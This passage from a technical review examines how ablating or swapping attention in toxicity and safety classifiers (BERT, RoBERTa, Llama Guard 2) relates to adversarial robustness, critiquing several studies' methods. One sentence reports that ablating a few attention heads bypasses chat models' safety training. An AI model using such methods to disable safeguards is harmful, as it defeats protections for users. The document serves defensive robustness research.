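Researchers can replace a head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts (mean ablation), or with its output on another text (resample ablation). The choice matters more than it seems. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe all three as different doses of the same intervention. Let $a$ be a component's output on a text, measured along one direction, and $a'$ its output on a matched text with the opposite label. If $\bar a$ is the midpoint of the two, replacing the output with a value $v$ gives a dose of

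$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\bar a - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component's signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite label. Suppose a head's output is 5 on an insult and 3 on a harmless version of the same sentence:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the insult | Dose on the harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 4 |
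| Average over texts of which 8% are toxic | 3.16 | −0.84 | 0.84 |

Zeroing this head makes both sentences look far more harmless than a real harmless sentence does, so it biases every verdict toward harmless instead of just removing the head's influence. Replacing the head's output with its average over mostly harmless texts has a similar but weaker effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, also warns that zeroing can push a model's internal values outside their normal range. An average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts is a better default, although Ahmad and colleagues note that it is neutral only on average, not for every pair of texts.

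### When other components make up for a missing head

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant, because other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another's effect increased. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, notes that models can lose most of their heads and still perform acceptably.

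*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates compensation from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the final logits without going through later components. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, later components have made up for about 0.3.

This matters more if the two classifiers compensate by different amounts, which they may. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and found that compensation for one of its heads grew steadily with training before shifting abruptly. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 in both of our classifiers, but the control compensates for 0.2 of it and the adversarially trained classifier for 0.6. Ablation would show drops of 0.8 and 0.4, and we would wrongly conclude that adversarial training had halved the head's contribution.

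Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation isn't a reaction to the damage. Some components push against the head all the time, and ablating the head simply takes away what they were pushing against. They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons and measured what each later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Within the normal range of the signal, the contribution followed a nearly straight line:

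$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

For example, with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.6$, a component lowers the correct logit by 0.4 in the intact model and raises it by 0.2 once the signal is gone. It therefore hides 0.6 logits of the drop. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had picked components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ for other components. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

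True-or-false verdicts are similar to the "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts of Llama Guard 2, so the same method would be worth trying on safety classifiers. Researchers could test each head at several doses between 1 and −1 and compare the slopes in the two classifiers, which is more informative than comparing the effects of a single deletion.

Researchers can also ablate heads in groups to catch backup heads, but the results can be erratic. In *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025) looked for the most important connections between components in a sentiment classifier. They kept those connections intact and fed the others values from an altered text. On English reviews, the full classifier was 89.9% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% with the top 50 connections, but only 59.7% with the top 75. They attribute this to different texts depending on different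 connections, so a set chosen on average importance can help with some texts and hurt with others.

Walkowiak and colleagues also concluded that connections involved in Polish word endings make the classifier more robust. But most of their larger sets scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this conclusion depends mainly on the smallest sets.

### The toxicity classifiers of Furniturewala and Zubiaga

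Furniturewala and Zubiaga carried out the most relevant ablation study, using human-written comments from the Jigsaw dataset and machine-generated statements from the ToxiGen dataset. In the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, they zeroed each head in turn, first on 10,000 ordinary texts and then on texts where their attack had succeeded. For Llama Guard 2, they used 500 ordinary ToxiGen statements and 1,000 attacked ones.

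The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost on ordinary text without its most important head, and how many it regained on attacked text without its most vulnerable heads. Accuracy on attacked text started at 3.3% for Llama Guard 2 and close to zero for the others.

| Classifier | Lost on ordinary text, one head off | Regained on attacked text, one head off | Regained on attacked text, five heads off |
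|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 5.0 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 11.6 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.6 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.5 | 23.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | 4.0 | 37.3 | 40.2 |

These are large effects for a single head out of 144, or out of 1,024 in Llama Guard 2. The BERT and RoBERTa results held up on attacked texts that Furniturewala and Zubiaga hadn't used to choose the heads. Chat models may have a similar weakness, since *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that ablating a small set of heads bypassed their safety training.

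On Jigsaw, the most important head for ordinary text was also the most vulnerable. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call it a bottleneck that the attack exploits. On ToxiGen, the important and vulnerable heads were largely different, and Llama Guard 2's two top-ten lists had no head in common. In their conclusion, they write that important and vulnerable heads are disjoint, which contradicts their Jigsaw results.

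On both datasets, the most vulnerable head was head 5 in layer 9 for BERT and head 1 in layer 6 for RoBERTa. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this consistency to the architecture. But both BERT classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, as did both RoBERTa classifiers, so it may come from those weights instead. Testing BERT models pretrained with different seeds could show which explanation is right.

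In Llama Guard 2, the effects of the vulnerable heads overlap heavily. Switching off the top five one at a time regained 37.3, 33.0, 20.4, 25.5 and 28.8 points, which adds up to 145, but switching them all off together regained only 40.2. Many of the same texts probably return to the correct label whichever of these heads is switched off.

### Recovery or a tilt toward "harmless"?

A serious problem with the Jigsaw results is that most of the successful attacks made the classifier call a harmless comment toxic. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 4,443 of those successes (88%) were on harmless comments. For RoBERTa, at least 1,832 of the 2,415 successes (76%) were on harmless comments.

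A classifier that labeled every text harmless would therefore do very well on these attacked texts. The table compares its accuracy on them with that of head ablation and FGM, the adversarial training method that Furniturewala and Zubiaga used.

| Jigsaw classifier | One head off | Five heads off | FGM, before its decline | FGM, after its decline | Always answering "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
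| BERT | 50.6% | 85.0% | 42.7% | 10.9% | at least 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 70.6% | 76.9% | 69.0% | 12.4% | at least 75.9% |

RoBERTa's accuracy with five heads off is suspiciously close to the share of harmless comments. Fortunately, Furniturewala and Zubiaga also published results for test sets with different shares of toxic text, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of comment. If the share of toxic texts is $r$, the overall gain is

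$$G(r) = r\,G_{\text{toxic}} + (1-r)\,G_{\text{harmless}}.$$

With two heads off, BERT on Jigsaw gained 66.5 points when 10% of the attacked texts were toxic and 7.3 points when 90% were. Solving the two equations gives a gain of about 74 points on harmless comments and about zero on toxic ones. The same calculation for all four classifiers gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Classifier, two heads off | Attacked, toxic | Attacked, harmless | Ordinary, toxic | Ordinary, harmless |
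|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | +74 | −21 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | +97 | −41 | +3 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +13 | +34 | −2 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +40 | +26 | +1 | −3 |

When the heads were switched off on Jigsaw, the classifiers caught almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had hidden, and they missed many more unattacked toxic comments than before. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that these heads selectively detect toxic text. That seems right, but it also means that most of the apparent recovery comes from the classifiers labeling comments "harmless" more often. A fairer test would reset the threshold after switching off the heads, so that the classifier flags the same share of ordinary harmless comments as before.

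According to the abstract, switching off one head lowers accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points. On the balanced test set, however, RoBERTa lost 11.6 points on Jigsaw without its top head. We would expect a drop as small as 0.6 points if almost all of the ordinary test comments were harmless.

The ToxiGen gains are smaller but more convincing. About half of the attacked statements were toxic, and accuracy rose on both the toxic and the non-toxic ones, while accuracy on unattacked statements hardly changed. Some of the gain may still come from the attacks being fragile, since almost any change to a classifier can undo some of them. Ablating random heads would show how much. Llama Guard 2's results have no published breakdown by label, so its 37-point gain could also come partly from a shift toward predicting one label.

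The tilt also makes the study's findings about demographic groups harder to interpret. With two heads turned off, BERT's accuracy on attacked Jigsaw comments rose by 90.0 points for comments about Hindus and 49.7 points for comments about Black people. Furniturewala and Zubiaga take such gaps as evidence that individual heads encode unequal vulnerability. But if turning the heads off mostly restores "harmless" verdicts, the gain will be larger for any group whose attacked comments were mostly harmless.

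### Why did FGM training collapse?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared head ablation with retraining by FGM and by data augmentation, which adds altered texts to the training data. Head ablation matched or beat adversarial training on Jigsaw, but data augmentation worked best on ToxiGen. They explain the difference by saying that the verdict depends on one head in the Jigsaw classifier and on many in the ToxiGen classifier.

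This explanation might also account for the collapse of FGM on Jigsaw, where accuracy on attacked text fell to 10.9% and 12.4% as training continued. If the verdict depends entirely on one head, training may be unable to protect it. But this is an inference, because Furniturewala and Zubiaga mapped the heads only in the undefended classifiers.

Other possibilities include catastrophic overfitting, which can happen with single-step attacks such as FGM, and the same imbalance that distorted the ablation results. Early in training, a classifier that rarely labels comments toxic would score well on attacked texts that are mostly harmless. As it learned to recognize more toxic comments, its score on these texts could fall even if it became no more vulnerable to attack.

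Furniturewala and Zubiaga also don't say whether they made new attacks against the retrained classifiers. If they reused the old ones, the 69.0% before the decline may only show that attacks on one model often fail on another. To find out what happened, researchers could save the FGM classifier at every epoch, make new attacks against each version, report results for toxic and harmless comments separately, and repeat the head ablation on each version.

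### Replacing attention between a text and its attacked version

Attention replacement tests whether an attack works by changing where the heads look:

1. Choose attacked texts whose tokens line up one to one with those of the original.
2. Run the original text and save the attention weights of every head.
3. Run the attacked text with the saved weights in place of the ones the heads would compute. The value vectors still come from the attacked text.
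4. Calculate the share of the damage that this repairs.
5. Do the reverse by running the original text with the attacked text's attention.

With $z$ for the logit of the correct label, the share repaired is

$$R = \frac{z_{\text{replaced}} - z_{\text{attacked}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

If the logit falls from 2.0 to −1.0 under attack and restoring the original attention raises it to 1.4, then $R = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8$.

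A high $R$ means restoring attention is enough to undo most of the attack. If using the attacked text's attention on the original text also makes the classifier misjudge it, the change in attention is enough to cause the error by itself. If it doesn't, the attack also depends on the changed words. If neither replacement has much effect, the attack works mainly through the value vectors or the feed-forward networks.

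Many attacks don't meet the first condition, because misspellings often split a word into more tokens and inserted distractors always add tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes corruptions that add or drop words from this kind of analysis for the same reason. For inserted distractors, researchers can meet the condition by adding neutral words with the same number of tokens to the original text.

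### What restoring attention fixed in 2023

Shen and colleagues used attention replacement to motivate a defense for BERT. To examine which tokens received the most attention in attacked texts, they joined the top five tokens from each of the last six layers and scored the result with a classifier. With a toxicity classifier for tweets, the scores for a tweet and its attacked version differed by 0.53 on average, while masking 10% of a tweet at random changed the score by only 0.006. They concluded that attacks draw attention to tokens irrelevant to the task.

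The scores don't quite prove that, because the attacks also change the words. In one example, an attack turned "Great" into "Grande" in a product review. Even if the heads attend to the same position, the top tokens will score differently because the word there has changed. Comparing the positions that receive attention would avoid this problem.

They then took attacked texts that had all fooled the classifier and replaced the attention in every layer with the attention from the original text. With this change, a fine-tuned BERT classifier labelled 87.0% to 90.6% of these texts correctly, depending on the attack. With other ways of adapting BERT that train far fewer parameters, the figure ranged from 75.8% to 100%.

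These percentages may come from small samples. 86.96% matches 20 correct answers out of 23, and 90.62% matches 29 out of 32. If the first sample had 23 texts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 95%.

The results also need a baseline, and the same paper supplies one. Shen and colleagues tried two random defenses on attacked reviews that had all fooled the undefended classifier. One was dropout, which switches off a random 10% of the network's internal values. The other was their own method, which masks a varying number of the tokens that receive the most attention. This is the share of attacked texts that the fine-tuned classifier then labelled correctly:

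| Change to the classifier | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the original text | 87.0% | 90.6% | 87.3% |
| Masking the most attended tokens | 61.6% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Dropout | 44.0% | 53.4% | 40.6% |

Dropout uses no information from the original text, yet it corrected about half as many errors as restoring the original attention did. The comparison is rough because only the first row is restricted to texts that align. Still, restoring attention clearly does more than disturb a fragile attack.

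Results from the deeper layers also call for caution, because the original attention weights there depend on token vectors that already contain a lot of information about the original text. Suppose a head attends to the separator in harmless texts and to the insult in harmful ones. Copying its attention then reveals to the classifier whether the text is harmful. Researchers could test for this by copying attention from an unrelated text with the same length and label. If that also repairs the verdict, the copied weights are supplying the label rather than correcting where the head attends.

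A more recent paper on language models, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), found different results when it tested models on reasoning tasks with corrupted words. Using the clean text's attention on corrupted content made the results significantly worse in three of four models. Restoring the content alone helped significantly in only one. Restoring both recovered 45–71% of the loss, and in every model this was more than the sum of the two separate effects. The paper suggests that the models attend to the fragments of a corrupted word because they need them to work out what the word was, in which case taking that attention away would do harm.

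The two studies used different models, tasks and corruptions, so the newer one doesn't refute the older one. Still, its results make it risky to assume that attention on strange tokens is always a mistake, because close attention to a token like "id1ot" may be correct in a safety classifier.

### Exchanging attention between the two classifiers

To test whether changed attention explains the benefit of adversarial training, researchers can run the same attacked text through both classifiers and exchange their attention weights. The tokens and heads line up, even if the attack inserted words, because both classifiers read the same text and come from the same checkpoint. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses a similar method to move internal values from a specialized language model into its base model, and reports the effect as a share of the gap between the two models.

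There are four possible outcomes:

| Control with the trained classifier's attention | Trained classifier with the control's attention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes robust | Loses its robustness | The change in attention accounts for the gain |
| Becomes robust | Stays robust | The new attention is enough, but other changes also protect the classifier |
| Stays vulnerable | Loses its robustness | The new attention works only together with other changes |
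| Stays vulnerable | Stays robust | The gain comes from other parts of the network |

The third outcome might also occur because attention from any other model disrupts a classifier whose other parts were trained with its own. Researchers can test this by putting attention from one control classifier into another. If accuracy on ordinary text drops, the swap itself does damage. The attacker should also target each combination directly, because a combination may resist existing attacks simply because it is a different model.

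Even the first outcome wouldn't prove that training improved the way heads compute attention, because a head's attention weights also depend on the token vectors it receives. If training gave "observations" and "terms" nearly the same vector, attention would become more stable without any change to the query and key matrices. To test this, researchers can exchange only those matrices and let each classifier compute its own attention weights. If the control becomes robust with the adversarially trained classifier's attention weights but not with its query and key matrices, the improvement probably came from changes in the token vectors.

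Shen and colleagues had an adversarially trained classifier but didn't report an exchange like this. Their classifier would have been a poor test anyway. A2T training raised TextFooler's success rate from 47.5% to 53.7%, so there was no gain in robustness against that attack to explain.

If the exchange fails because the other parts of the network don't fit the new attention, researchers can retrain those parts around it. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) does this with image models. A new network with random weights copies all its attention from a trained one and learns everything else. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that copying attention doesn't always carry over the trained model's benefits. For safety classifiers, the retraining should use only ordinary text, so that any robustness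 in the new classifier has to come from the copied attention. The experiment also needs a comparison classifier that receives the control's attention and the same retraining.

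## What before-and-after comparisons have found

Researchers who have compared models with and without adversarial training disagree about whether it sharpens attention. They disagree partly because they studied different models, from recurrent networks to image transformers, and partly because almost every study defines "sharper" differently.

### Recurrent text classifiers

Kitada and Iyatomi trained a recurrent network in six ways on each of ten datasets. Jain and Wallace had used the same network to argue that attention isn't explanation. The table shows results for five of the six training methods on two sets of movie reviews, SST (sentences averaging 18 words) and IMDB (full reviews averaging 171 words). Agreement is the Pearson correlation between the words' attention weights and their gradient-based importance. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly.

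| Training | F1, SST | Agreement, SST | F1, IMDB | Agreement, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.27 | 0.652 | 88.77 | 0.788 |
| Adversarial, on word vectors | 79.61 | 0.647 | 89.65 | 0.838 |
| Random noise, on attention scores | 81.90 | 0.531 | 89.79 | 0.628 |
| Adversarial, on attention scores | 81.72 | 0.852 | 90.00 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial, on differences between attention scores | 82.20 | 0.876 | 90.21 | 0.861 |

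The sixth method steered perturbations of word vectors toward real words, and its results were almost the same as those in the second row.

Perturbing word vectors, the usual form of adversarial training, hardly changed agreement on SST and raised it on IMDB. Agreement rose on eight of the ten datasets, but the changes on the four classification datasets were small, from −0.009 to +0.050. The largest increase, from 0.459 to 0.657, was on a question-answering task where accuracy also rose from 45.1% to 79.5%. The ordinary model had learned this task badly, so its attention was a poor baseline. Kitada and Iyatomi give one figure per dataset and method, with no spread across seeds, so the smallest changes may be noise.

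Perturbing the attention scores, the inputs to the softmax, had a much larger effect on SST, but on IMDB it raised agreement less than perturbing word vectors did. On a set of posts about baseball and hockey, perturbing the scores lowered agreement from 0.891 to 0.868.

The random perturbations, which serve as a control, raised F1 on SST slightly more than adversarial perturbations of the same scores did, but they lowered agreement to 0.531. Only the gain in agreement therefore required an adversarial direction. Kitada and Iyatomi suggest that random noise smooths the gradients around the training texts, so the gradients no longer pick out the useful words.

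Kitada and Iyatomi concluded from heatmaps of example sentences that training on perturbed attention scores tended to focus attention strongly on a few words. The evidence for this concentration is the heatmaps, not the higher agreement, because two nearly flat sets of numbers can also agree.

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Write $s_t$ for the attention score of word $t$, $a_t$ for its attention weight, $h_t$ for its vector, and $\bar h = \sum_t a_t h_t$ for the output of the attention layer. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\bar h$, then

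$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_t} = a_t\, G\cdot(h_t - \bar h).$$

If one word has nearly all the weight, $\bar h$ is nearly the same as that word's vector, so that word's term is close to zero. The other terms are also close to zero because their weights are close to zero. Small changes in the scores therefore have little effect on the loss.

If a text has two words with equal attention scores, raising one score by 1 moves that word's weight from 0.50 to 0.73. If one word's score is already 4 higher, lowering it by 1 only moves the word's weight from 0.98 to 0.95. A model can therefore reduce the effect of perturbed scores by attending to fewer words. Perturbing word vectors doesn't encourage concentrated attention as directly, so the heatmaps are weak evidence about ordinary adversarial training.

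Concentration could also explain part of the rise in agreement. Backpropagation through the weighted average multiplies each word's share of the gradient by its attention weight, so a word that gets most of the attention will tend to get most of the gradient too.

The method in the last row perturbs each score in proportion to how much it differs from the others, after scaling the differences to a total length of 1. Suppose one word has a score of 1.0 and the other two have 0.9 and 1.1. The differences are (0, 0.1, −0.1), which become (0, 0.71, −0.71). If the other two scores were 0 and 2, the scaled differences would be the same. Nearly equal scores therefore get perturbations as strong as those for clearly separated scores, and Kitada and Iyatomi attribute the method's clearer attention to this.

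The before-and-after comparisons describe their models as robust partly because accuracy on ordinary text stayed about the same when the models were trained with larger perturbations. The finished classifiers weren't tested against attacks, so the results link attention to a training method and not to accuracy under attack.

### Agreement with human rationales

The most direct support for the popular account comes from a follow-up by Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the model's own prediction the most:

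$$r = \underset{\lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid s+r)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the list of attention scores, $p$ gives the predicted probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the model can also train on unlabelled text. For SST, Kitada and Iyatomi added 50,000 unlabelled sentences to the 6,920 labelled ones.

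One study compared attention on movie reviews with the passages that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The AUROC, here the chance that a word from a marked passage gets more attention than a word outside those passages, was 0.563 for the ordinary model. Virtual adversarial training raised it to 0.581 when it perturbed word vectors, 0.646 when it perturbed attention scores, and 0.651 when it perturbed the differences between attention scores.

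Attention did move toward the words that people consider important, but it remained a poor guide to them. The model with perturbed word vectors is again the closest to standard practice, and it gained only 0.018. The ordinary model had no unlabelled text, so part of even this gain could come from the extra data. The two virtual methods used the same kind of data, so the gap between 0.581 and 0.646 is more convincing.

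Agreement between attention and gradients also rose. On SST, it went from 0.652 for the ordinary model in the first paper to 0.779 with perturbed word vectors and 0.898 with perturbed attention scores. The follow-up gives 0.852 for the ordinary model, with the same F1 score as the first paper. This is probably a copying error, since 0.852 is also the result for adversarial training on attention scores. If it were correct, virtual adversarial training on word vectors would have lowered agreement.

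Kitada and Iyatomi also tested choosing unlabelled sentences that resembled the training texts instead of random ones. For the method that perturbs differences between scores, this raised the agreement between attention and gradients on SST from 0.901 to 0.941, while F1 rose only from 83.22 to 83.26. Attention can evidently match the gradients better without the classifier becoming noticeably more accurate.

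### More even attention in GPT-2

*On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* reports the opposite change in attention. Its defense doesn't train on attacked texts or change the model's parameters, so it isn't adversarial training. The underlying classifier is GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model, with a prefix of ten learned positions before the text in every layer. Ordinary prefix-tuning trains the prefix for the task and then leaves it fixed.

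The defense adds a second prefix, which it adjusts while the classifier is in use:

1. Run the training texts that the classifier gets right, and save the vectors at the position where it gives its answer.
2. In each layer, find the main directions in which these vectors vary.
3. For each new batch of texts, adjust the second prefix so that the vectors at the answer position lie closer to those directions.

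The third step reduces $\lVert H(I-Q)\rVert$, which measures how much of the new vectors the main directions don't explain. The rows of $H$ are the new vectors in one layer, and the matrix $Q$ projects onto the main directions. The step needs no labels, and the best-performing version applies it only to the bottom three layers.

The researchers also adversarially trained an ordinary prefix, using perturbed word vectors. This table gives the accuracy of the three versions on short movie reviews. PWWS replaces words, TextBugger mostly changes spelling, and the trigger attack puts the same three words before every review.

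| Version | No attack | PWWS | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prefix | 92.5% | 16.6% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| Adversarially trained prefix | 93.6% | 30.6% | 25.0% | 4.9% |
| Ordinary prefix plus second prefix | 92.6% | 50.4% | 46.7% | 85.7% |

The attention maps compare only the first and third versions, so they don't show what adversarial training did. In one example, TextBugger turned "one from the heart" into "One from te hart", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. With the second prefix, the last layer spread its attention almost evenly over the text. The researchers saw similar changes in three reviews attacked with PWWS. In one of these, the version that adjusts only the bottom three layers still gave "entertainment" and the words of the task question more weight than the rest of the text.

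The researchers caution that this evenness applies to the vectors entering the last layer, not to the original words. By then, earlier layers have mixed information between positions, so an even average can still depend mostly on one word. The maps also leave out attention to the prefix and rescale the rest, so they don't show how much attention the text received in total.

For the trigger attack, the researchers multiplied each attention weight in the last layer by its gradient and ranked the tokens by the result. They then recorded the percentile rank of the highest-ranked trigger word, where 100% is the top. This averaged 67.7% with the ordinary prefix and 61.7% with the second prefix. The difference is statistically significant, but it looks too small to explain a rise in accuracy from 5% to 86%. A random ranking would put the highest of three tokens at about 75% on average, so by this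 measure the trigger didn't stand out even before the defense.

A second measure, how often the top-ranked token was the same as in the original review, fits the results better. The top token matched 48.1% of the time with the ordinary prefix and 71.6% with the defense in the bottom three layers. When the defense adjusted all 24 layers, it pushed the trigger down almost as far, to 62.1%, but the top token matched only 34.6% of the time. This version was also substantially less robust to triggers, so ignoring the trigger evidently doesn't guarantee that the model recovers the word that matters.

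Both measures are flawed for our purposes because they average over every position in the text, and GPT-2 predicts the next word at each one. In the last layer, attention from a position affects only the prediction at that position, so most of the score reflects which tokens help GPT-2 predict the next word, and only the part from the final position relates to the verdict.

### Why even attention can be stable

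Both concentrated and even attention could go with robustness. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning* doesn't measure whether the evenness caused the gain, but there is a theoretical reason it could help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves that the maximum possible difference between two attention maps shrinks as the minimum possible entropy of the attention rises, and entropy is higher when attention is more even.

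For example, suppose a text has eight tokens and a head's scores for them never differ by more than 1. The weight on any one token then stays between 0.05 and 0.28, so no attack can move it far. If the scores can differ by up to 5, the weight can be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.95.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a lead of 4 protected a word's weight, because that calculation assumed the attacker could change a score by only 1. Attention can be stable because one token's score leads by more than the attacker can change it, or because no token's score can lead by much. Entropy can therefore either fall or rise as robustness increases.

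### Image transformers

An image transformer splits a picture into square patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. It usually has a classification token too, so the same measurements can be used, although an image has no words that typically signal harm.

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of DeiT-S, an image classifier with six attention heads per layer. The adversarially trained version trained on images in which an attacker could change every color value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. It correctly classified 66.4% of ordinary images and 35.6% of images attacked this way.

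In one comparison, researchers plotted the classification token's attention row for each head in the last layer of an ordinary model and a robust one. In the ordinary model, the maps were mostly sparse and similar across heads. In the robust model, attention concentrated on the object in the picture, and different heads attended to different parts of it. Croce and Hein saw a similar contrast in XCiT, a model with a different form of attention.

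The robust model attended more to the relevant part of the image, but its heads don't appear to have become narrower. The ordinary model's heads were already sparse, but they didn't attend to useful places. Croce and Hein call the robust maps more interpretable, but they judge them by eye and don't measure entropy or the overlap between heads.

The comparison also lacks a control. Croce and Hein took the ordinary model from a public library and the robust one from another research group, so the two differ in more than adversarial training. They point out that the robust model's attention maps resemble those of DINO, an image model that learns without labels. If a quite different training method produces similar maps, they aren't a reliable sign of adversarial training.

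Another of their experiments suggests that attention isn't necessary for this kind of focus. They placed a small adversarial patch at each position in an image and measured how much damage it did. In the adversarially trained models, but not the ordinary ones, the patch did most damage where it covered features typical of the object's class. The same pattern appeared in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with no attention heads. A model can therefore learn to rely more on the object through parts other than attention, and a safety classifier might learn to rely on harmful words in the same way.

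Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image transformer, ViT-B/16, on 10,000 images that were either blurred or noisy. They made six versions, with three strengths of each corruption. The corruptions don't depend on the model's weaknesses, so the experiment resembles a noise arm more than adversarial training in the strict sense.

Training on blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, with the best result from the strongest blur. But it barely affected accuracy on noisy images, and the same was true of training on noise and testing on blur. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed either. If the training had taught the model to attend to objects in general, we would expect some benefit to carry over to other kinds of images.

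The entropy results are hard to use because Gao and colleagues interpret the sign of their measure inconsistently. For each layer, they calculated the difference in average attention entropy between an original image and its corrupted copy. They take a negative difference to mean that attention is more concentrated on the corrupted image, but elsewhere they interpret a high positive difference the same way. They report that the difference was highest in the model without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made attention on blurred images narrower relative to the originals under the first interpretation and broader under the second. Their conclusion that fine-tuning may help the model focus on specific patches fits only the first. For noise, the gap between the models was limited to roughly layers 2 to 5.

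Even if the sign of the difference were settled, it wouldn't show whether attention became sharper overall. Suppose fine-tuning raises the entropy from 3.0 to 3.6 on an original image and from 3.5 to 3.7 on the blurred one. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, although attention has become broader on both images. The comparison also didn't include a model fine-tuned on uncorrupted images, so part of any change could come from fine-tuning itself.

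Gao and colleagues also looked at sparse features. A transformer can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, so each entry usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and training pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero. Each direction is called a feature, and the ones with nonzero strengths are active. In a text model, one feature might be active on people's names and another on insults.

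One study trained autoencoders on the next-to-last layer of the original model and of a model fine-tuned on strongly blurred images. In each model, it compared the features of an image with those of its blurred copy. The similarities had nearly the same distribution in both models. Fine-tuning therefore improved accuracy without making the features of a blurred image noticeably more like those of the unblurred one. However, the comparison covered only the image patches, so it could miss a change in what the classification token collects from them.

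When the researchers applied the model's output layer to the classification token after every layer, the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models than in the original. The effect was stronger for blur than for noise. This change could come from attention or from the feed-forward networks, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Features and circuits in GPT-2 Small

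Elimadi's study of GPT-2 Small has the best controls, although it doesn't measure attention weights. Elimadi trained every version on the same billion tokens. For the adversarial versions, the attack took ten gradient steps on the word vectors. Elimadi trained six of these, varying the attack strength and the weight on the adversarial loss, then chose the most robust one that passed two checks.

The first check was whether the model could still do its task of finishing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The control was 99.6% accurate and the robust model 99.4%. The second check compared the ten-step attack with a single-step one, to catch models that resist only weak attacks. The ten-step attack raised the loss by 1.642 nats in the control and by only 0.362 in the robust model.

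The robust model did get worse at another task, completing a range of years, where its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442. If Elimadi had compared the models only on that task, a simpler mechanism in the robust model might only have reflected its weaker performance.

Elimadi counted how many sparse features were active at the positions that matter for the names task. The robust model had 1,196, which is 26% fewer than the control's 1,612. Two more pairs of autoencoders with different seeds gave similar reductions. But the task wasn't concentrated in a smaller share of the active features. Elimadi estimated each feature's effect on the answer and counted how many features made up 90% of the total effect. There were 343 in the control, or 21% of its active features, and 276 in the robust model, or 23%.

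Next, Elimadi compared circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that can perform a task largely by themselves. In this analysis, GPT-2 Small has 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward networks) and 32,491 connections, or edges, through which earlier parts of the network feed later ones.

To find a circuit, Elimadi estimated each edge's effect on the answer and kept the $k$ edges with the largest effects. Those edges carried their normal values. All the others carried values from a corrupted sentence in which the two names had swapped places. The circuit's faithfulness is

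$$F(k) = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $Y$ is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. For example, suppose that $Y$ is 3.0 for the full model on the normal sentence and −3.0 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scores 2.4 has a faithfulness of $5.4/6.0 = 0.9$. At a faithfulness of 0.5, the circuit would score zero and have no preference between the names. This is a different meaning of faithfulness from the one Crothers and colleagues studied, which concerns whether an explanation picks out the words that affect a verdict.

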